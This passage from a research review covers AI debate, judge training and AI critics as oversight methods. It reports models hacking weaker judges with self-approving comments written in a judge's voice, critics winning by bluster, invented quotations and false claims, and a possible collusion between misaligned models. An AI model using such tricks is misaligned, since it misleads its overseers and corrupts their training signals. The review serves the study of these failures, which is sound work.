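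N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7.

To improve the agents' judgement, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a mathematics problem several times, then showed it solutions with its two most common answers and rewarded it for reaching the correct one. The reward came from an answer key. They compared a vote among five copies with a vote after one round of discussion, averaging over four sets of competition problems:

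| Model | Ordinary training: vote → discussion | Discussion training: vote → discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Discussion added almost nothing without the special training, but with it the gain over a vote reached nearly five points for the largest model. However, discussion uses ten responses, five before and five after, while the vote uses five. When Liu and colleagues took a vote over 32 samples from the same trained models on three of the problem sets and four samples on the other, the vote scored 37.4%, 60.2% and 65.0%, higher than discussion in every case. A vote over exactly ten responses would be a fairer test.

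Pulici and colleagues trained separate critics. They rewarded a critic more for being right when most of the models that answered first were wrong, and little for repeating an answer that all of them had right. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% to 41.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two other versions of the same model, which their developers had trained on much more data, scored 43.1% and 44.3% in the same kind of discussion.

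## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

In most experiments so far, the debaters were existing models instructed to debate. Training makes the judge's job harder, because over thousands of debates a debater can learn winning tricks that nobody would have thought to prompt for. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters learn to win. Experiments from 2026 tested whether the trained model's own answers become more accurate, which is the purpose of debate training.

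### Training debaters to defend assigned answers

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters based on Claude 2. Two copies read a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't see, and each wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's argument. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so this version left out replies. The judge, another model, scored each answer, and a debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score.

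Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement comes from training the judge rather than from better debating, because each figure averages over weaker and stronger debaters. Accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters became more skilful.

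Keeping the judge fixed makes it easier to test what the debaters have learned. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, using human verdicts from earlier debate and consultancy experiments. Before fine-tuning, it had sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates, without changing this judge any further.

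They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The usual method records only which speech did better. This variant also takes account of the margin, by training the model towards a target preference:

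P(speech 1 preferred to speech 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge is 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is 80%. If the figures are 80% and 79%, the target is about 52%, so a near-tie has little effect on the model.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the debater's training used no answer key. Similar training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no better at telling which answers were right.

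Arnesen and colleagues also separated several possible reasons for debate's advantage. These figures average over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate readings whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine points come from hearing a case for both answers and comparing them, and at most two come from the debaters answering each other or having trained against an opponent. Debates with no replies were just as accurate, so refutation seems to have contributed little, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be the main reason debate works.

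Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, although the drop in quotation was barely significant. The debaters' win rates under a new judge, GPT-4o, correlated closely with those under the original judge (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

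The judge in this experiment was a far more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The researchers also assigned the answers that the debaters defended, as Radhakrishnan had done. So neither experiment shows whether a model trained this way would give more truthful answers when it can choose what to defend.

### A cheap substitute for training

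In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to test debate rules before paying for a training run. They imitated training by generating many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and gave a probability that the solution was right.

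Best-of-n selection means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one the judge rates highest. If the pool holds N solutions and a solution has rank k, counting from the worst, the chance of ending up with it is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-rated solution is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% under random choice. Raising n simulates more training. The researchers can optimise the critic separately by keeping the critiques that lower the judge's rating most. Even this substitute for training costs about $500 per question in calls to the debater.

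The main test used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs that Sonnet 4.6 usually failed. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy even as the ratings rose. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On the proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate on these proofs.

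Optimising the critic made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. If this held in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic with good instructions and skip self-play. But the margins of error were wide, and the researchers call the question unresolved. They suspect their questions were too easy, or that they hadn't optimised the proposer enough for a stronger critic to matter.

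On individual programming problems, a critique's success often depended on a single calculation. One faulty program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For two arms, each one step long, the formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, because it takes one step to reach an arm, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other arm. The stronger critique therefore persuaded the judge of the right conclusion with a wrong calculation, which the judge could not work through because its answer was limited to one word.

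Selection also leaves out an important part of training because it can only pick from responses the model already gives, one question at a time. During training, a model can discover a trick that fools the judge on one problem and then use it on all the others.

### Better proposals under a misled judge

In another 2026 experiment, a team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. It ruled after a single critique in one version, and in another after the proposer had replied and the critic had answered. Both versions produced more accurate proposals than a single-player baseline, in which the judge rewards one model's answer without a critic. Training on verifiable rewards produced more accurate proposals than either version.

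Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the version with replies, its accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, for instance calling a sound solution incomplete. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then attack the proposal in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

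The proposer could still improve because reinforcement learning of this kind compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge accepts correct answers 10% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.06, so correct answers score 0.04 above it on average and wrong ones 0.04 below. Training still favours the correct answers, but only weakly, and it would not favour them at all if the judge rejected both kinds equally often.

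The researchers call these results signs of life and warn against reading much into them. Their published curves show only one run of each method, with a single random seed. They had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They had not tested a critic that stays fixed during training, or checked how much of the gain came from telling the debaters to seek the truth. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all four methods gave similar accuracy, and that judge also began to reject correct proposals, though more slowly.

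### Debate against a fixed, weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a larger Google DeepMind experiment on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights were frozen. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

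The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One set of weights plays both roles with different instructions, so what the model learns as critic also affects it as proposer. Each player can reason before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results, except in a separate run with verifiable rewards.

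| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% |

Verifiable rewards serve here as an approximate ceiling, since they amount to a judge that is always right. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less precise than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single run with verifiable rewards. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of the published range, the same 2.11 points would be about 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. They add that this probability is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

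After accuracy peaked in the single-player baseline, it fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. This difference matters more in practice than the peak itself, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because its learning rate was set four times lower to keep training stable.

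### Measuring judge hacking

The reward can't show whether a judge is being fooled, since it rises both when answers improve and when the judge becomes easier to convince. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

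Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and 30 are wrong:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 | 27 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Hacked by the critic | 10 | 1 | 39% | 0.16 |

The judge hacked by the proposer is still right 72% of the time, but it could score 70% by accepting every answer. The MCC shows how poorly the judge now distinguishes good answers from bad. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

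In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily in the single-player baseline while the reward rose, but it stayed stable for much longer with debate. This is the main evidence that debate reduced judge hacking, and it is stronger than the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

The transcripts show that the baseline model learned to fill its solutions with comments approving its own work, written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

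In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, each placed on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model answered 128, assuming that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any later point. The judge accepted the model's solution, which included the reassurance "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the critic's name in the debates, but this set-up had no critic.

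Such tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller with a model judge than with verifiable rewards, probably because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. Best-of-n selection can't reveal this kind of hacking.

### What the opponent adds

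With debate, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop the same set of tricks. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped. In one case, the proposer's answer depended on an equation having three positive solutions, and the critic showed the judge in fewer than 100 words that it had only one. The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

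Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable. They suggest that the model keeps learning mathematics for longer when persuasion brings less reward. A 2026 repeat of the 2018 image experiment gives some support to the idea that an opponent holds persuasion back. A fixed judge saw four of an image's 36 patches, chosen by a search program that could see all of them. When the program played alone, searching harder for convincing patches made the judge less accurate on all six versions of the data, by 3.1% to 22.8%. When it had an opponent, searching harder hardly changed the judge's accuracy.

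But debate never did more than 2.9% better than a lone player that picked its patches without optimising. When the researchers trained the judge on patches chosen by these players, the lone player did about as well as the debaters. The opponent had mostly prevented damage from over-optimisation, rather than helping the judge settle questions it couldn't otherwise settle. The image experiment is far from mathematics or language, so this is only a possible explanation of the DeepMind result.

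### Stopping the critic from winning everything

Debate left the proposer with an incentive to fool the judge and gave the critic the same incentive. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers expect debate training to usually end this way unless developers restrict the players.

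Their solution was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deduct reward for every word over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge, so a tighter limit may keep out sound objections as well as bluster.

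The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think some of this advantage is desirable because it pushes the proposer to write solutions that are hard to attack. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Users will see only the proposer's first answer, so the critic may even lie, as long as that answer improves. Their critic models fell short of this ideal, relying on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

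Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and another instructed it to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training. By the end they rarely did, and they behaved the same under both prompts, because the critic received more reward when the judge rejected the proposed solution.

To find out when the players stopped learning, the researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles of forgetting and relearning that Irving and colleagues had feared.

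The critic may have stopped improving because it had trouble conveying to the judge which solutions were correct. In a separate test, the researchers froze the proposer and trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdicts learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, while one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

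### Weaker judges and deceptive instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The single-player baseline hacked this judge quickly. A single critique from a trained critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge and a reply led to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, a reply had not helped the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit, but their critics had no incentive to mislead.

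In the debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Accuracy still improved because the judge's verdicts favoured correct solutions on average.

The researchers also told the proposer to solve each problem and then present a subtly wrong answer as correct. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as with normal instructions. The model learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

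This is a mild test. The single-player baseline also overcame the deceptive prompt, so debate explains only part of the result. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to train away than a goal the model acquired during earlier training, a case Kenton and colleagues leave to future work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin before models become misaligned.

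### Simpler methods that did worse

A simpler method is to show the judge two solutions and reward the one it prefers, much as raters compare responses in preference training. In a preliminary test, the model hacked the judge faster this way than in a single-player run with a similar number of votes, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This happened even though a correct solution beside a wrong one might be expected to expose the error. The researchers did not set aside any problems for this test, so it doesn't show how well the tricks would carry over to new problems.

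Asking the proposer to write short, numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster, possibly because formatting took effort that the model needed for the mathematics.

Debates with a fixed critic did no better than the single-player baseline in other preliminary runs. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, while Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. Both findings could be right, because choosing the best of ten solutions gives the proposer little chance to adapt to a fixed critic, whereas a long training run gives it time to learn what the critic misses. But the DeepMind paper gives few details of these runs, and the fixed critics may just have been poor.

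### Why two teams disagree about judge hacking

The team that trained Qwen saw judge hacking get worse during debate training, while the DeepMind team saw debate reduce it. The teams were partly measuring different things. The Qwen team compared the judge with itself earlier in the same debate run, whereas the DeepMind team mainly compared debate with a single-player baseline in which the judge deteriorated quickly. Both teams found that debate produced more accurate proposals than the baseline when the judge was weak, and both saw critics try to win by bluster.

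Critique length is probably an important difference. The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while the DeepMind critics were limited to 150 words. Without limits, the DeepMind critics had also dominated the game. The Qwen critics spoke last in both versions of the debate, and their main judge was a small model that the researchers had done little to prepare. The DeepMind judge could reason at length, and its instructions warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

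Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the problems in its dataset, and they think this is why the other team restricted how long it could reason. If most proposals are correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has few real errors to find and can win only by attacking sound work. On harder problems, more proposals are wrong, so the critic has more chances to win by pointing out real errors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 150-word limit on the critics and no other changes would help settle the question.

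### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments used human judges during training, partly because of the labor required. The Qwen team ran 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. Khan and colleagues' judges took roughly nine minutes per debate, and at that rate people would need about 7,700 hours to judge a single run. A developer could instead train a model to imitate a smaller number of human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did. But debaters would then be rewarded for exploiting the model's errors as well as those of the people it imitates.

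The DeepMind judge and debaters also came from the same model family and probably had similar training data. People might resist tricks that fool such a judge, or fall for others that don't work on it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. If they are right, a model judge is a realistic choice, but auditors would still need to catch errors that the judge and debaters share.

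The 2026 training runs used only mathematics problems with known answers, which let researchers measure judge hacking. But developers don't need debate for such problems, because verifiable rewards work better. On open-ended tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, a critic may have no decisive error to point to, and a merely persuasive objection may be harder to tell from a good one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on open-ended tasks and estimating the truth with a more powerful model that isn't used in training. This could show whether debaters are misleading a weak judge, as long as the same arguments don't mislead the stronger model.

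The experiments also don't compare debate with preference training on human ratings. The single-player baseline resembles preference training, but its reward comes from a model asked whether an answer is correct, not from people asked which answer they prefer. A direct comparison would train copies of the same model with each method, using equal amounts of raters' time and computing power. One group of raters would compare answers and another would judge debates. The researchers would then test both trained models on questions whose answers the raters didn't know.

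## Do AI critics help people find faults in a model's work?

A developer can also skip the debate and have a model write a critique of an answer, which a person reads while judging, with no reply from an opponent. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave model judges nearly all of debate's benefit, so this simpler method may lose little of it. Software companies already review code in a similar way.

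### How the incentives differ from debate

A critic in a debate is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, but an assistant critic's reward doesn't depend on the verdict. Its developers train it to write critiques that people find useful, so a false objection should lower its reward if the rater notices. However, the proposer can't reply, so only the reader can expose a fault that the critic has invented.

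The proposer's incentives also change. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that an answer does well in a two-step debate if people reject the critique of it, whereas with an assistant critic it does well if people who have read the critique still find no flaw. Suppose a summary gets an important date wrong and the critic mentions only a spelling mistake. In the two-step debate, the judge dismisses the objection as trivial and the summary wins. With an assistant critic, the reader may still notice the date, but has to examine the whole answer, which debate was designed to spare the judge.

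### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested whether AI critiques help people find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote summaries and about 15,000 critiques, and the researchers trained a GPT-3-style model to imitate both. In a typical example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

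Contractors then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They reported a flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

People with an AI critic's help might report more flaws simply because they accept bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had contractors hide a flaw in some summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The contractors who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques from readers with help to be valid, and 73% of those from readers without it. So the critic led people to real flaws, although they still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

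Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the summaries weren't hard to judge without help. Model-written critiques also didn't clearly help contractors pick the better of two summaries, as raters do in preference training, although human-written critiques did help.

### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't explain

A critic can help people only with flaws it can explain. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model could produce good answers, recognise flawed ones and explain the flaws. The model wrote two answers to each question. To measure production, the researchers picked one of the two at random. To measure recognition, they picked the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To measure explanation, they had the model criticise both answers and a person judge how valid and serious each criticism was, then picked the answer that these judgments favoured.

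On the summaries, models' ability to recognize flaws led to better picks than their ability to explain them, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. The same gap appeared in logic puzzles, but it reversed in addition and reading-comprehension questions, probably because a perfect checker vetted the critiques there.

A model may correctly predict that a summary is flawed without being able to name the flaw. Suppose one contractor writes in long, loose sentences and often leaves out something important. A model trained on thousands of labelled summaries could learn that summaries in this style are usually flawed. It could then give a new one an 80% chance of being flawed without identifying any omission. Saunders and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with their summaries. A critic may also leave out a flaw that it could describe. Their critic learned by imitating contractors,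 so it was unlikely to raise an objection that no contractor would have written.

These gaps matter for training because, if the reward depends on critiques, answers whose flaws are hard to explain will score too well and the model will learn to produce more of them. In a test with pairs of honest and misleading summaries, choosing between them by the strength of the best critique was always less accurate than choosing by the model's direct estimate of whether a flaw existed. The researchers concluded that a simple two-step debate wouldn't work as well as ordinary preference training on this task. However, their model for rating critiques may have favoured nitpicks, which would make critiques look weaker than they are.

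Critiques have an advantage when the labels are wrong. If programmers haven't noticed a certain kind of security hole, a model trained on their labels learns to rate code containing it as safe. A critic that describes the hole lets a programmer check whether it is there.

### Bugs planted in code

Two years later OpenAI built a critic for computer code, CriticGPT, on the basis of GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

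1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes a description of it. The bug should be hard enough that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one mentions the bug, invents problems or complains about trifles, and how good it is overall.
3. OpenAI uses the overall ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

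Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, also wrote critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. On code with planted bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural errors that somebody had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's also in 63%. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT's critiques containing fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

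The critic was also useful outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

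All these figures come from OpenAI, which didn't release the data, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

### Invented faults

In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged this as insecure, since a folder called "/safedir_private" would pass too. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the task required nothing more.

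McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. They could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

With a larger bonus, the critic writes longer critiques that report more real bugs and more invented ones. Nobody knew which setting would produce the best training data. When contractors edited the critiques, they and the critic together invented fewer faults than the critic alone and caught a similar number of bugs. They still invented more faults than people working without the critic.

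The purpose of catching bugs is to judge code more accurately, and critiques did not significantly help people do this in the team's test. The team collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one correct and one not, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic a single attempt. This experiment is better evidence than the preference rates, because a test suite had already established which solution was correct.

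### A critic trained on preferences

OpenAI built CriticGPT to repair a weakness of RLHF, but also used RLHF to train it. Because the critic's reward came from overall ratings, a confident tone or a serious-sounding objection could raise it, as could finding a real bug. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

The planted bugs limit this problem. A contractor who has inserted a bug knows at least one thing a good critique must mention. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a planted bug for reference, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests. But the critic also learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

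CriticGPT is therefore better described as an improvement to preference training than as an alternative. People still reward what they prefer, but they judge a critique of a fault they know about, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar answer. If contractors can't tell a real fault from an invented one, the critic's reward is no more reliable than the ratings it was supposed to improve, unless something else checks the critic. OpenAI also didn't test whether training a model on ratings made with the critic's help leads it to write better code.

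### Code reviewers in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained critic on all its own code. The critic is part of Codex, the company's programming agent, and can search the whole project and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given a short piece of code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025) report that the Codex critic was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

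They trained it to make fewer comments and get more of them right, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They value a comment as

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the result is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, a net loss, so the reviewer should not make the comment.

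When a critic supplies the reward in training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance, an over-sensitive check that misses as little as possible. The Qwen experiment is a reason not to make the check too sensitive, since a judge that rejected nearly everything gave the proposer only a weak signal.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. That is encouraging but doesn't show that the comments were right, because a programmer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. Programmers made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, although Trębacz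 and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on Codex's code and human code.

Measurements from outside the laboratories are less flattering. *OpenCodeReview* compares several reviewers on a list of known faults:

| Reviewer | Comments that matched a known fault | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
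| OpenCodeReview | 25–38% | 12–20% |

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) tests its own team's tool, shown in the last row, so it isn't a neutral source. Reviewers are also marked down for reporting a real fault that isn't on the list. Still, the table clearly shows the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues described. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CR-Bench* that reviewers designed to find every hidden issue can report so many false ones that the real ones are hard to pick out.

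Some faults depend on what people want from a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files programmers use to instruct coding agents. OpenCode and Claude wrote substantial reviews but recovered only 3.9% and 3.2% of what human reviewers had raised. In one project, the author had decided to focus on one version of Python and leave graphics processors for later, and Codex recommended the opposite of both decisions.

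*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found a possible drawback to accepting a critic's advice. Code grew more in length and complexity when programmers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people. This is only an association, and some of the extra code may have been necessary.

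### When people rely on the critic

A critique can also lead people away from faults they would have found alone. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom began with a review written by ChatGPT. They found a greater number of minor problems than developers working unaided, but not a greater number of serious ones, and the review strongly influenced what they did.

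*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a clearer loss in fact-checking. Raters who saw an assistant's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on claims the assistant got wrong. This is a reason not to show people a critic's conclusion with a persuasive case for it.

Often no person comments on a code change proposed by an AI agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 39,122 review comments on such changes to popular open-source projects, and agents wrote about 72% of the comments. Some maintainers may have checked the changes without leaving a comment.

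### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

If a model will use the critique to revise its work, developers can train the critic on how well the revision turns out instead of on human ratings. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

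They tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder writing the programs. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

| Feedback before revision | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| The model's own critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic trained on examples only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
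| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Much of the gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. The critic trained on examples led to more repairs than the model's own critiques did, but it also led the model to break more programs that already worked. Reinforcement learning discourages invented faults that cause such breakage, because the critic gets no reward when a working program is spoiled. It does not penalize invented faults that the programming model ignores.

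A critic rewarded only for the other model's result can get full credit for vague advice, such as "check the second step", when the other model finds the error by itself. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this indirect reward wasn't enough to train a satisfactory critic. Its method first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then rewards it for improving the other model's answers. For mathematics, *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for both a correct verdict and a better revision.

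The teams that built these critics also evaluated them, but they used tests and known solutions, which depend less on opinion than ratings do. This limits the method to tasks where verifiable rewards already work. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) extends it to other tasks by judging which of the revised answers is preferable, so it relies on preferences again. Like CriticGPT, these critics are trained separately from the model whose answers they criticise, whereas Kenton and colleagues trained proposer and critic together.

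### Grading against a rubric

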